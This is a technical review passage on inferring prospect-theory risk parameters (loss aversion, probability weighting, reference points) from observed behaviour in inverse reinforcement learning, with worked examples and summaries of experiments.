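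But the agent in this test was entropic, with one parameter to find. They report that the fitted value function coincided with the true one in every case for entropic agents. The prospect function seems to behave differently in their results. On the trend from this test, the distance at 10,000 trajectories would be about 0.0003, but for the prospect function it was 0.015, about fifty times as much. The extra data didn't clearly help either, since the five agents with a tenth as many trajectories had distances from 0.015 to 0.047. The agents were different, so the comparison is rough, but the search, rather than the amount of data, seems to have limited accuracy when there were several parameters to find.

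The theoretical guarantee is weak for small samples. Ratliff and Mazumdar bound the distance in each state by the fitting error plus a term that shrinks with the number of visits to that state. With eight actions and 95 percent confidence, that term is still 0.86 after 1,000 visits, and the largest possible distance is 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 295,000 visits. Results in the simulations were far better than this worst case, but in most settings researchers can't ask a person for even 1,000 trajectories.

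Shen and colleagues had much less data when they fitted the learning model to people. Their 30 participants played stockbrokers who invested between 0 and 3 euros at a time in a fictitious stock. Each investment also influenced which of seven market states came next. Each participant played 80 rounds of three decisions, which gave 240 choices for fitting six parameters: two multipliers, two exponents, the choice precision and the discount factor. Because the participants were still learning how the market worked, Shen and colleagues tracked the participants' estimates from trial to trial instead of assuming settled values.

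Investing heavily led to the best sequence of states, and 17 of the 30 participants mostly followed it. Six kept to the most cautious route, which lost money on average. The model that transforms surprises beat ordinary Q-learning by 500 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. A model that transforms rewards beat it by only 23. This is good evidence for the form of the surprise-based model, but a model can score better even when one person's λ and exponents are poorly determined.

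### Real prices, simulated passengers

Ratliff and Mazumdar's other example concerns a passenger who wants a ride in Washington, D.C., at five in the morning. The passenger sees a price multiplier of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2 and either takes the ride or waits for the price to change. A passenger who is still waiting at the end has to take the ride at the current price. The travel times came from Uber's published statistics, and the price changes came from two weeks of prices recorded in November 2016. When the multiplier was 2.2, it had a 55 percent chance of staying there for the next three minutes and a 9 percent chance of dropping straight to 1.0, the normal fare.

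The passengers, however, were simulated. Averaged over ten starting points, the distance between true and fitted policies was between 0.006 and 0.013 for the prospect function, about as small as on the grid. These agents all had λ = 1, so the averages don't measure how well the method handles loss aversion. In separate plots for agents with different degrees of loss aversion, the fitted policies were also close to the true ones, and the more loss-averse agents were more willing to take the ride.

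A real passenger's reward would not be known. It consists of the fare, which is in the data, and the passenger's satisfaction, which Ratliff and Mazumdar set to fall linearly over time. Someone who pays double at five in the morning may be loss-averse or may have a plane to catch. The method can distinguish these only if someone has already measured how much that person values arriving on time. The 2020 journal version omits this example.

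### Equal policies, unequal parameters

All these tests measure success by how close the fitted model's policy is to the demonstrator's. A small distance shows that the model predicts the demonstrator's choices in the environment where the analyst observed them, but λ, α and β could still be wrong, because different parameters can produce the same choices.

The person who accepts the bet 20 times in 100 offers is an extreme case because there is only one choice frequency to fit. The parameters in each row of the following table reproduce that frequency exactly, so the policy distance between any two rows is zero. The last column shows what the same parameters imply for a lottery ticket that pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing.

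| λ | α and β | Probability of accepting the bet | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.48 | 1 | 0.20 | 20.8 dollars |
| 2.23 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 14.0 dollars |
| 1.58 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.1 dollars |

A grid with many squares and eight actions in each puts far more constraints on the parameters than one bet does, and may well determine all three. Ratliff and Mazumdar's tables don't show whether it does, because they list policy distances rather than fitted parameters. A parameter-recovery test on the same simulations would have shown this.

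Mazumdar and colleagues found that even two measures of policy can rank the same fits differently. They fitted a logarithmic and an entropic function to a simulated agent whose multipliers had a ratio of ten to one, with both exponents at 0.5. The logarithmic fit was closer to the agent's policy on average, but it made the agent too cautious and got the most likely path wrong. The entropic fit got that path right, but its average error was more than four times as large.

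Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, studied a related problem, in which the reward is known and the demonstrator maximizes the expected utility of the total return. They prove that two utility functions can both explain a policy perfectly but have no optimal policy in common once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Observing the same person in several environments narrows down the utility function, but their guarantee of a unique one requires the optimal policies for every possible environment of a given size. They assume a demonstrator who never errs. Noisy choices can reveal more, because their frequencies indicate how large the differences in value are, but only if the analyst knows the choice precision.

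Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step problem with money as the reward. Ten of them chose differently depending on how much they had already collected. In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, the action values depend only on the current state, so the model cannot represent these ten people's choices unless the analyst adds past winnings to the state.

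### What the analyst had to assume

Ratliff and Mazumdar's method can in principle estimate the choice precision and the discount factor along with the value function, but they held both at their true values in the tests. With people, assuming the wrong precision gives the wrong λ. In the bet example, the same 20 acceptances would have given a λ of 3.15 if the analyst had assumed η = 0.05 instead of 0.1, and 2.22 if the analyst had assumed η = 0.2. Ratliff and Mazumdar also kept the reference point at zero throughout, and in the journal version they describe how to estimate it as an open question. Nar, Ratliff and Sastry took up that question separately.

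The model also has no probability weighting function (w), and the distortion that v produces instead can be the opposite of the one in prospect theory. With two possible outcomes, λ at 1 and both exponents at 0.88, the demonstrator treats a 5 percent chance of the better outcome as 3.4 percent, whereas the 1992 weighting curve raises it to 13 percent. The model overweights small chances only if the exponents are above 1 (at 2, 5 percent becomes 19 percent), which contradicts the diminishing sensitivity that prospect theory assumes. Most of the 30 investors had fitted exponents below 1, so under this model they underweighted small chances of a good result.

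The most important assumption is the reward itself. If it omits something that affects the expert's choices, such as the risk of bankruptcy, the effect can look like loss aversion. Chen found that it can also look like prospect theory's change in attitude to risk between gains and losses, because an agent that maximizes expected reward avoids risk near bankruptcy in a growing environment but takes risks there in a shrinking one. The bet has the same problem, since someone with no loss aversion also accepts it 20 times in 100 if losing the 100 dollars does them 228 dollars' worth of harm.

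## Which parameters could unlimited data determine when the reward is unknown?

Ratliff and Mazumdar gave their program the reward. In most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the analyst must also infer the reward, and some of the resulting uncertainty would remain however long the analyst watched the demonstrator. To isolate that remaining uncertainty, suppose the analyst knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with those frequencies. If several values fit them equally well, the analyst cannot tell which is correct from more data of the same kind.

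### Units, zero points and curvature

Choices depend only on the product of the choice precision (η) and a difference in value, so multiplying the value function (v) by some number c and dividing η by c leaves the predicted choices unchanged. For the person who takes the sure 100 dollars over the gamble for 130 nine times in ten, values of 57.5 and 44.0 with η at 0.16 fit exactly as well as values of 575 and 440 with η at 0.016. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, removes the ambiguity by convention, giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The usual prospect-theory formula also sets the scale by convention, giving a gain of one unit a value of 1. These conventions are not based on anything about the person, so an η from one study means little in another study with different outcomes.

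Suppose the reward is unknown, and the analyst allows each outcome of a commute (arriving early, on time or late) its own reward R. If the true rewards are 60, 20 and 0 and the commuter's reference point (x0) is 20, arriving early is a gain and arriving late is a loss. With the 1992 medians, the three outcomes have values v(R − x0) of 25.7, 0 and −31.4. In a one-shot choice, the reward and the reference point affect behavior only through these three values. Another analyst could therefore set the rewards to 25.7, 0 and −31.4, with a reference point of zero, exponents of 1 and no loss aversion, and predict exactly the same choices. Even unlimited data on such choices could not separate the curvature, the loss aversion (λ) and the reference point from the reward.

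The data can still partly identify the reference point. The weights of a mixed gamble need not add up to 1, so probability weighting (w) can reveal which outcomes the commuter treats as gains, though not how far above the reference point they lie.

The two explanations make different predictions when the reference point moves. Suppose one route gives an even chance of arriving early or late, and another always gets the commuter there on time. The uncertain route is worth 0.421 × 25.7 − 0.454 × 31.4, or about −3.5, so the commuter prefers the certain one. After weeks of roadworks, the commuter has come to expect to be late, and x0 falls to 0. The uncertain route is now worth 0.421 × 36.7, or 15.4, while arriving on time is worth 14.0, so the preference reverses. The analyst who attributed everything to the reward predicts no change. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*,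 Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspect that when a robot learns from people using a model that assumes expected utility, the learned reward will similarly mix up what people value with how they respond to uncertainty.

Even if we assume cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the data can't determine the zero point of the reward scale. Adding the same constant to every reward and to x0 leaves R − x0 unchanged, so rewards of 160, 120 and 100 with a reference point of 120 describe the same commuter. Over several steps, whether the constant cancels depends on the form of the model. In the step-by-step form, it still cancels if x0 is the same at every step. In the whole-return form, a trip of three undiscounted steps adds the constant three times and a trip of five steps adds it five times, so no single shift of the reference point offsets both. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review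 of models of travel behavior, notes that in ordinary IRL, adding a constant is likewise harmless only if the length of the episodes is fixed or otherwise controlled.

The unit of reward matters too if the exponents α and β differ. When the analyst divides all rewards by 100, the value of a gain shrinks by a factor of 100^α and the value of a loss by a factor of 100^β. A larger η can make up for one of these factors, but λ has to make up for the difference between them:

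new λ = old λ × 100^(β − α).

If the reward is measured in a unit 100 times larger and β − α = 0.1, a λ of 2.25 becomes 3.57, although the person behaves exactly as before. One of the simulated agents in Ratliff and Mazumdar's tests had exponents of 0.7 and 1.5, and the same change of unit would turn its λ of 5 into 199. An analyst who works with money can report the currency, but an inferred reward has no natural unit, so λ has no definite size unless the exponents are equal. Equal exponents are therefore a convenient assumption, whether or not people satisfy it.

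### Curvature or probability weighting?

Rankings of gambles that pay x dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing cannot determine whether a cautious person is less sensitive to large amounts or more pessimistic about probabilities. Each gamble has the value w(p) × x^α, and raising all these values to the same positive power keeps the gambles in the same order. Someone with the weights w(p) and the exponent α therefore ranks them exactly like someone with the weights w(p)^(1/α) and a linear value function. For example, a gamble for 130 dollars with probability 0.8 is worth the same as receiving 73.8 dollars for sure, both to a person with α = 0.88 and w(0.8) = 0.607 and to a person with α = 1 and w(0.8) = 0.568.

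Adding a second prize distinguishes the two people. If the gamble pays 50 dollars instead of nothing when it doesn't pay 130, it is worth 97.6 dollars to the person with α = 0.88 and 95.4 dollars to the person with α = 1. Only the first would turn down a sure 96 dollars to take the gamble. The two parameters are therefore identifiable from gambles with several prizes, but in this example the two valuations differ by only about two dollars.

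Choice frequencies contain more information than rankings. Under the noisy choice rule, they reveal how large the differences in value are, and changing η can't make the differences of a curved value function match those of a straight one. But this depends on the rule being right. If people's consistency depended instead on the gap between the certain amounts that two gambles are worth to them, both value functions would predict the same frequencies. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) makes the stronger claim that choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise. It mentions an analysis by Buschena and Zilberman in which assuming noise of constant size favored alternatives to expected utility, but no alternative did better than expected utility on the same data when the size of the noise could vary.

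Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest recording how long people take to decide, because people usually choose faster when one option is much better than the other. Suppose a person picks option A over option B more than half the time. An unusual noise distribution could produce that majority even if B were better on average, but then the choices of B would tend to be quick. If the choices of B are comparatively slow, A must be better, whatever the noise distribution. Response times therefore make the inferred rankings more trustworthy, but they don't help with α and w in gambles with a single prize, because different combinations of α and w can produce the same rankings there.

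### Weighting or mistaken beliefs?

Someone who acts as if a 5 percent chance were 13 percent may know the true probability and overweight it, or may believe the chance is 13 percent. Either way, they make the same choices among gambles with a single prize. A reliable statistic could change those choices by correcting a mistaken belief, but it wouldn't affect someone who already knows the probability and overweights it.

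This problem arises in insurance, where an analyst sees which policy a customer bought but not what the customer believed about the risk. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and O'Donoghue, 2013) estimated the curvature of utility together with "probability distortions" from choices of insurance deductibles, and found substantial overweighting. The neutral term is appropriate because the distortions could come from either probability weighting or mistaken beliefs about risk. A companion article, *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013), proposes a way to separate the two, which requires choices among money gambles that have more than two outcomes and that do not all rank the outcomes in the same order.

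The ranking matters because decision weights depend on how the prizes rank, while beliefs are about the events themselves. Suppose rain, cloud and sun are equally likely tomorrow, and a ticket pays 30 dollars for rain, 20 for cloud and 10 for sun. With γ at 0.61, the decision weights are 0.336 for the best prize, 0.177 for the middle one and 0.487 for the worst. If the value function is linear, someone who distorts probabilities this way values the ticket at 18.5 dollars. So does someone who does not distort probabilities but believes that rain, cloud and sun have probabilities of 0.336, 0.177 and 0.487. If the rain and sun prizes are swapped, the weights move with the prizes, so the person who distorts probabilities still values the ticket at 18.5 dollars. The person with the mistaken beliefs now values it at 21.5 dollars, because they think sun is the most likely outcome.

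In a Markov decision process, these beliefs concern the transition probabilities. Analysts usually assume that the demonstrator knows these probabilities, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that did not need this assumption. The researchers took the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form of servers' beliefs so that they could infer how servers thought serve direction affected their chances. Because a game has only two outcomes, the inferred beliefs could include some probability weighting. When the reward is also unknown, the learned reward can compensate for errors in the model. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that it can absorb beliefs and constraints if the model leaves out relevant states.

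### One environment fits every set of parameters

Observing a person's behavior over many steps in a single environment does not restrict the CPT parameters at all if the reward for each state and action can take any value.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what can be learned from one environment about someone who maximizes expected reward with noise. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, which leaves n numbers undetermined. The state values (V) can serve as these n numbers, because for any choice of them, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

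The same construction works for CPT in its step-by-step form. Choose any CPT parameters, any η and any state values. If π(a | s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, the noisy choice rule with the smoothed maximum requires

Q(s, a) = V(s) + (1/η) log π(a | s).

For each pair of state and action, the analyst now looks for the reward r(s, a) that satisfies

CPT(r(s, a) + d V(s′)) = Q(s, a),

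where d is the discount factor. Only r(s, a) is unknown. Raising it improves every possible result of the step by the same amount, so the left side rises continuously and eventually passes through any given number. There is exactly one solution for each pair. Any λ, any exponents and any weighting curves therefore reproduce the observed policy perfectly.

In the simplest case, all state values are zero. Rawat and Rust point out that in ordinary IRL, the logarithm of the observed choice probability is then a reward function that fits any behavior. For CPT, the corresponding reward is the one whose value under v equals that logarithm divided by η.

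State values other than zero produce more lifelike explanations. Suppose the commuter can take the highway, with an even chance of arriving early or late, or side streets, which always get them there on time. The commuter takes the highway on 20 percent of days. Let η be 0.1 and d be 0.9, and let the state values be 100 for arriving early, 0 for arriving on time and −100 for arriving late. These are the rewards that explain the behavior under two sets of parameters:

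| Reward for | Expected reward | CPT with the 1992 medians |
|---|---|---|
| driving on the highway | −13.9 | 23.7 |
| driving on side streets | 0 | 0 |
| arriving early | 100 | 187.4 |
| arriving on time | 0 | 0 |
| arriving late | −100 | −74.6 |

In one column, the commuter dislikes the highway. In the other, the commuter enjoys it but avoids it because of the risk of being late. In both, the commuter takes the highway on exactly 20 percent of days, so a longer record of the same commute can't distinguish them. But if the chance of arriving early rises from 50 to 60 percent, the commuter who maximizes expected reward takes the highway on 60 percent of days, while the one who follows CPT takes it on only 38 percent.

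The argument requires a value function that is continuous, increasing and unbounded in both directions, as the 1992 function is. If the function is bounded, there may be no reward low enough to explain an action that the demonstrator very rarely takes. Every action must also have a nonzero probability of being chosen, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the task has a fixed last step, the reward must also be free to vary with time. If it has no last step, the CPT recursion can have several solutions, because loss aversion may magnify differences in state value more than discounting shrinks them. The observed policy is then consistent with the reward, but other policies may be too.

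Kwon and colleagues rescale the decision weights to add up to 1. The value of a step can then drop abruptly when one of its outcomes changes from a loss to a gain, so more than one reward may solve the equation. The construction also works for people who learn from surprises. In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, v must average zero over the surprises, and raising r(s, a) raises that average continuously until it reaches zero. Their method therefore depends on knowing the reward. The construction does not carry over directly to the whole-return form, where the value of an action depends on what the person has already collected and there is no separate equation for each state-action pair.

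### What would settle the parameters?

If outcomes are known amounts of money and the analyst treats dollars as the reward, the reward's unit and zero point are fixed, and loss aversion cannot be absorbed into it. The analyst can then use varied gambles to separate v from w without assuming a formula for either. For example, someone with the 1992 median parameters values an even chance of 100 or 20 dollars the same as an even chance of 117.5 or 10, and an even chance of 117.5 or 20 the same as an even chance of 135.3 or 10. The weights are the same in all four gambles, so raising the larger prize from 100 to 117.5 must add as much value as raising it from 117.5 to 135.3. The first increase is 17.5 dollars and the second is 17.8, so v is curved, whatever the shape of w. Once v is known for gains, gambles with a single prize at different probabilities determine w, and a similar procedure with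 losses and mixed gambles determines the rest.

Helzner proves a related result for people who maximize expected utility. Their choices between gambles with stated probabilities determine the utilities and the choice precision together, provided there are at least as many gambles as outcomes, the gambles differ in enough ways, and the choices connect them. The proof does not include probability weighting.

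Even if the reward is known, observing the demonstrator in only one environment is not enough to determine the utility function. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish between learning the utility function when the reward is known, learning the reward when the utility function is known, and learning both. They solve only the first problem and leave learning both to future work. For their identifiability results, they also assume that the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy are known, and their model has no probability weighting. They show that the utility function has no effect on behavior if every transition is certain, so data from such a task would be useless for learning it.

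Lazzati and Metelli use an example to prove how little can be learned from a single choice between risky actions. The demonstrator prefers an action that pays 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability to one that pays 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. If the utility of 0 is set at zero, this implies only that the utility of 1 is at least the sum of the utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. If the utilities of 0.25 and 1 are 0.01 and 1.99, the utility of 0.75 could be either 0.02 or 0.99. Suppose the second action instead pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, which gives it an expected utility of 0.597. The first action has an expected utility of 0.505 if the utility of 0.75 is 0.02, and 0.748 if it is 0.99, so the demonstrator switches to the second action only in the first case. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that imitation can fail for the same reason, because a policy that is almost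 optimal for one utility function compatible with the demonstrations can be far from optimal for another.

When the reward isn't money, the analyst can restrict its form instead. Tung and colleagues make it a weighted sum of five features of a robot's trip, including progress toward the goal, with a weight of 0.30, and collisions, with a weight of −0.25. A curved function of such a sum is generally not another weighted sum of the same features, so changing the weights can't make up for a change in the shape of v. But some outcomes have to combine features. Suppose the exponents are 1, the reference point is zero, and every outcome involves either progress or a collision, never both. A collision weight of −0.25 with λ = 2.25 then fits exactly as well as a weight of −0.5625 with λ = 1. An outcome with one unit of progress and one collision would distinguish them, because it is a gain of 0.05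 under the first pair of values and a loss of 0.26 under the second. Such combinations can also reveal curvature, because a curved v gives two gains together a different value from the sum of their separate values.

In simulations, Tung and colleagues fitted the reward weights and the CPT parameters together. For simulated users who followed CPT, the fitted model picked better actions than one that assumed expected utility. They conclude that such a learner can separate the reward weights from risk sensitivity. But they measured the value lost through the model's choice of action, and a model with the wrong parameters can still choose the right action.

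Economists often restrict the reward by assuming they know it for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust explain that this is exactly enough to identify the other rewards when the demonstrator maximizes expected reward and the analyst knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities. It is not enough with CPT, because all the information in the policy is needed to determine the remaining rewards, and none is left to determine λ or the weighting curves. For example, knowing that side streets have a reward of zero did not help with the commuter.

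Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same demonstrator in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if the environments' transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough. This result again assumes that the demonstrator maximizes expected reward with noise of known size. They also show that if the reward stays the same throughout, a single long task with a known last step can sometimes determine it up to a constant, because behavior changes as the end approaches.

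For CPT, comparing the number of equations and unknowns gives a rough guide. With ten states and three actions, each environment supplies 20 independent choice probabilities. There are 37 unknowns, made up of 30 rewards and seven other parameters: α, β, λ, γ, δ, x0 and η. By this count, at least two environments are needed, which together supply 40 probabilities. But the equations are nonlinear, so having enough of them does not guarantee a unique solution. In the step-by-step form with a constant reference point, the constant that cancels between the reward and x0 would remain unknown in any number of environments. The environments also have to differ in their outcome probabilities. If every uncertain step is an even chance between two results, the data determine w only at one half.

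Using different people instead of different environments adds a further assumption. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines experts who share a reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the experts followed CPT, they would also have to share λ and the weighting curves. Even one person may not behave consistently across settings. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) assumes that each household has the same risk preferences across three lines of insurance, and uses the household's deductible choices to bound its parameters. Bounds are more appropriate than a single estimate when several parameter values fit the data.

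The remaining option is to assume a formula for w, as most studies do. This resolves the ambiguity between α and w even for gambles with a single prize, because raising the 1992 weighting curve to a power does not produce another curve of the same family. If α is 1, matching the value of 73.8 dollars for the gamble with probability 0.8 requires a γ of about 0.567. A person with those parameters would value a 0.1 chance of 130 dollars at 25.1 dollars, compared with 19.3 for someone with α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61. An analyst who assumes the formula and observes 19.3 would therefore reject a straight-line value function. But a straight line with a differently shaped weighting curve fits both values perfectly. If the person's true weighting curve has that shape, the analyst will estimate α precisely but wrongly conclude that the value function is curved.

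## How is the reference point set, and can it be learned?

Even with a formula for probability weighting, the analyst must choose the reference point (x0), where losses end and gains begin. Harry Markowitz measured gains and losses from "customary wealth" and wrote in 1952 that a formula for that level would be convenient, but he had none to offer. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) quotes this remark and adds that nobody can rigorously test prospect theory while x0 is left open. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a wrong guess about x0 also distorts the estimates of the other parameters.

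### One commute, five reference points

Suppose a commuter is about to switch from the train to the car. Side streets always get them to work at 8:50, while the highway gets them there at 8:35 or 9:00 with equal probability. The reward is the number of minutes saved, and the commuter has the 1992 median parameters.

The status quo is what happens if the commuter changes nothing, which is now a 9:00 arrival by train. But the train arrived at 8:40 until the timetable changed last week, so a reference point based on recent experience would be earlier. The commuter may also judge arrival times against a goal, such as reaching their desk by 8:35, or against the best arrival time they can be sure of, which is 8:50, because the highway guarantees only 9:00.

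The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people compare outcomes with what they expected. In one version of their theory, a commuter who has settled on the highway expects to arrive at 8:35 or 9:00 with equal probability, and compares the actual arrival with both. This produces a gain of 25 minutes with probability 1/4, a loss of 25 minutes with probability 1/4, and no difference with probability 1/2. The theory also adds the ordinary value of the outcome, here the average number of minutes before 9:00. Without that term, any fully expected arrival time would be as good as any other. Kőszegi and Rabin left out probability weighting, but the last row of the table includes it, as Baillon and colleagues do.

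| What the commuter compares with | Reference point | Arriving at 8:50 | Value of side streets | Value of highway | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 9:00 | gain of 10 | 7.6 | 7.1 | side streets |
| Recent experience | 8:40 | loss of 10 | −17.1 | −12.5 | highway |
| Goal | 8:35 | loss of 15 | −24.4 | −17.4 | highway |
| Best guaranteed arrival | 8:50 | neither | 0 | −3.2 | side streets |
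| Expectation | the chosen route's own arrival times | neither, if expected | 10.0 | 6.2 | side streets |

Someone used to the old timetable sees 8:50 as a loss and gambles on the highway to avoid it. Someone who compares it with today's train sees the same arrival as a gain and accepts it. For the second person, no possible arrival is a loss, so loss aversion (λ) does not affect the choice, and the analyst cannot learn λ from such choices. In slides on travel behavior, Avineri says that other travelers' experiences and travel information also influence the reference point.

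### Which rule do people use?

Baillon and colleagues ran an experiment with 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova. Each participant made 70 choices between two gambles with up to four possible payoffs. One participant in three played out one of their choices for real and won 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly salary in Moldova at the time.

The experiment compared six rules for setting the reference point. Suppose one gamble pays 100 or 0 with equal probability, and the other pays 75 with probability 0.25 and 25 otherwise. A participant who follows the MaxMin rule compares every payoff with 25, the most they can be sure of getting. Under the MinMax rule, the reference point is 75, the lower of the two top prizes. The other four rules used the participation fee (the status quo), the most probable payoff, the expected value of each gamble, or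 the gamble itself, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory.

Baillon and colleagues put all six rules into the same model, so that no rule could fit best just because it was paired with a better value function. They estimated each person's rule together with the exponent, loss aversion, probability weighting and choice precision (η). They used Bayesian hierarchical modeling, which draws on the other participants' choices to estimate each person's parameters and pulls noisy estimates toward the group average. The second column below gives the estimated share of people who use each rule. The third gives the median λ among the 107 participants whom the model assigned to one rule with a probability of at least one half.

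| Rule | Share | Median λ |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 30% | 1.51 |
| MaxMin | 30% | 2.24 |
| The gamble itself | 20% | 2.23 |
| MinMax | 10% | 0.50 |
| Expected value | 6% | 2.44 |
| Most probable payoff | 1% | – |

The shares are uncertain by about six percentage points for the three most common rules, and they depend on the rest of the model. When Baillon and colleagues removed probability weighting from the two rules based on expectations, the share for the gamble itself fell to 10 percent and the share for MaxMin rose to 44 percent. But the status quo and MaxMin remained the leading rules in their robustness checks, together describing 60 to 75 percent of participants. The fitted model also correctly predicted about 70 percent of choices that were not used to fit it. Participants gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69 percent of the time, so a better rule would probably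 have explained little more.

The λ of 1.51 in the first row is misleading. All payoffs were positive, so people who used the status quo as their reference point could not experience a loss, and their choices contained no information about loss aversion. The estimate differs from 1 because the model assigned some probability to these people using another reference-point rule.

MaxMin is awkward for IRL because x0 depends on the available options. If a Markov decision process offers different actions in different states, a demonstrator who follows MaxMin has a different reference point in each state. To avoid this in experiments that include losses, Baillon and colleagues suggest giving one option in every choice a worst outcome of zero. As long as the other option can lead to a loss, people who use MaxMin then have the same reference point as people who use the status quo. Several of the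 studies of drivers and robot partners fix x0 at zero without this precaution.

Baillon and colleagues considered only rules that can be computed from the payoffs and probabilities on offer, so they did not test goals or past experience. In *Reference Point Formation*, Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues compared three candidates in a risky decision task. The status quo was again the most common reference point, followed by the earnings that the experimenter had told participants to expect, and then by the average expected earnings of their peers. The result for the experimenter's stated earnings suggests that task instructions can move the reference point, which matters to anyone who collects demonstrations.

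### Losses in name only

Experimenters can't easily take money from participants, so they usually hand out an endowment first and describe some outcomes as losses from it. Suppose someone receives 70 dollars and then chooses between losing 35 for certain and an even chance of losing 70 or nothing. With the 1992 medians and x0 at the endowment, the certain loss has a value of −51.4 and the gamble −42.9, so the person gambles. But if the person counts what they will take home, with x0 at zero, the choice is between 35 dollars for certain and an even chance of 70 or nothing. The certain amount then has a value of 22.8 and the gamble 17.7, so the person takes the 35 dollars.

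Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, tested which description people act on. They had 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students each make 100 choices between two lotteries, and paid each student for one choice picked at random. In 16 of the lottery pairs, the prizes were losses from an endowment, and another 16 pairs mixed gains and losses. The MBA students' stakes ranged from a loss of 500 dollars to a gain of 500 dollars.

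Most of the students behaved as if they evaluated the net payment. Rank-dependent utility, which weights cumulative probabilities as cumulative prospect theory (CPT) does but gives losses no special treatment, was the best single description of the data. Harrison and Swarthout call the finding "devastating" to the direct application of CPT to these students' choices.

There are two reasons to read the result more narrowly. First, Harrison and Swarthout found more support for CPT when people had to cover losses out of money they had earned, and people may not regard money they received a few minutes earlier as their own. Second, the net prizes were never below zero, so someone whose reference point is their wealth on entering the laboratory sees only gains, and for gains alone CPT is a form of rank-dependent utility. The experiment is strong evidence against placing x0 at the endowment, but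 these students could still be loss-averse about their own money. However, this defense moves the reference point after the results are in, which is the freedom that Baillon and colleagues complain about.

An engineer who sets the reward to −1 for a collision and +1 for progress, with the reference point x0 at zero, assumes that the demonstrator also sees collisions as losses and progress as gains. An experimenter who calls part of an endowment a loss makes the same kind of assumption about the subject. The minus sign reflects the engineer's description of the outcome, and the demonstrator may separate gains from losses at a different point.

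### Finding the reference point from choices

When the reward is known, choices can reveal x0, because people are most reluctant to gamble when the outcomes lie on both sides of it. Suppose x0 is 50 dollars, and a person chooses between a sure amount and an even chance of getting 10 dollars more or 10 dollars less than that amount. With the 1992 medians, the gamble's value is 1.5 higher than the sure amount's when the sure amount is 20 dollars, 4.6 lower when it is 50 dollars, and 1.1 lower when it is 80 dollars. The dip at 50 dollars reveals the reference point. A person who follows MaxMin would instead take each sure amount as the reference point, so the gamble's value would be 4.6 lower every time.

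The dip is easy to miss in noisy choices. At a choice precision of 0.2, this person takes the gamble 57 percent of the time at 20 dollars, 29 percent at 50 and 45 percent at 80, so the analyst needs dozens of choices to see the pattern. If the reward is unknown, a constant added to it can make x0 impossible to infer, as in the example of the commuter with unknown rewards.

Nar, Ratliff and Sastry (2017), in *Learning prospect theory value function and reference point*, tried to learn the value function (v) and the reference point together in the harder case of a sequential decision maker. In the surprise-based model that Ratliff and Mazumdar use, the reference point, x0, can have no effect on behavior. The demonstrator evaluates the difference between a surprise and x0, which has the same effect as subtracting x0 from the reward at every step. If the task never ends, this lowers every action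 value by x0 / (1 − d), where d is the discount factor. With x0 at 0.1 and d at 0.95, for example, all action values fall by 2. The differences between them stay the same, so the choices do too. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore note that x0 can be set to zero without loss of generality.

That is true of their grid, where an agent stays in its final square forever, but their simulated passenger's task ends when the passenger takes a ride. Each further period of waiting counts x0 against the passenger again, so a passenger with a higher reference point accepts a high fare sooner. An analyst who knows the penalty for waiting could estimate x0 from this, but without that knowledge could mistake a high reference point for impatience.

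### Reference points that move

A person's expectations change as they learn, so a reference point based on expectations should change too. *An Analysis of Decision under Risk in Rats* (Constantinople, Piet and Brody) studied rats that chose between guaranteed and uncertain rewards. The rats showed many of the biases that prospect theory describes in people. Their choices also depended on what had happened in earlier trials, which prospect theory does not predict because it assumes stable preferences. A learning model reproduced both patterns by using the prospect-theory value of each outcome to update the value of the chosen action.

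This is a problem for Ratliff and Mazumdar's method, which assumes that the demonstrator has finished learning. Loss aversion may not be stable either. In *Uncertainty and reward histories have distinct effects on decisions* (2025), rats worked on a task in which reward probabilities occasionally reversed and some blocks of trials were more predictable than others. Recent rewards and recent uncertainty each changed how strongly the rats responded to wins and losses. However, rats have to learn the probabilities from experience, and the effects could be weaker in people who know them in advance.

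The simplest model of a moving reference point shifts x0 a fraction of the way toward each new outcome. Long, Hou and colleagues combined CPT with reference points that change during a series of route choices (*Sequential Route Choice Modeling Based on Dynamic Reference Points*). They fitted the parameters to data from an experiment in which participants received different types of information.

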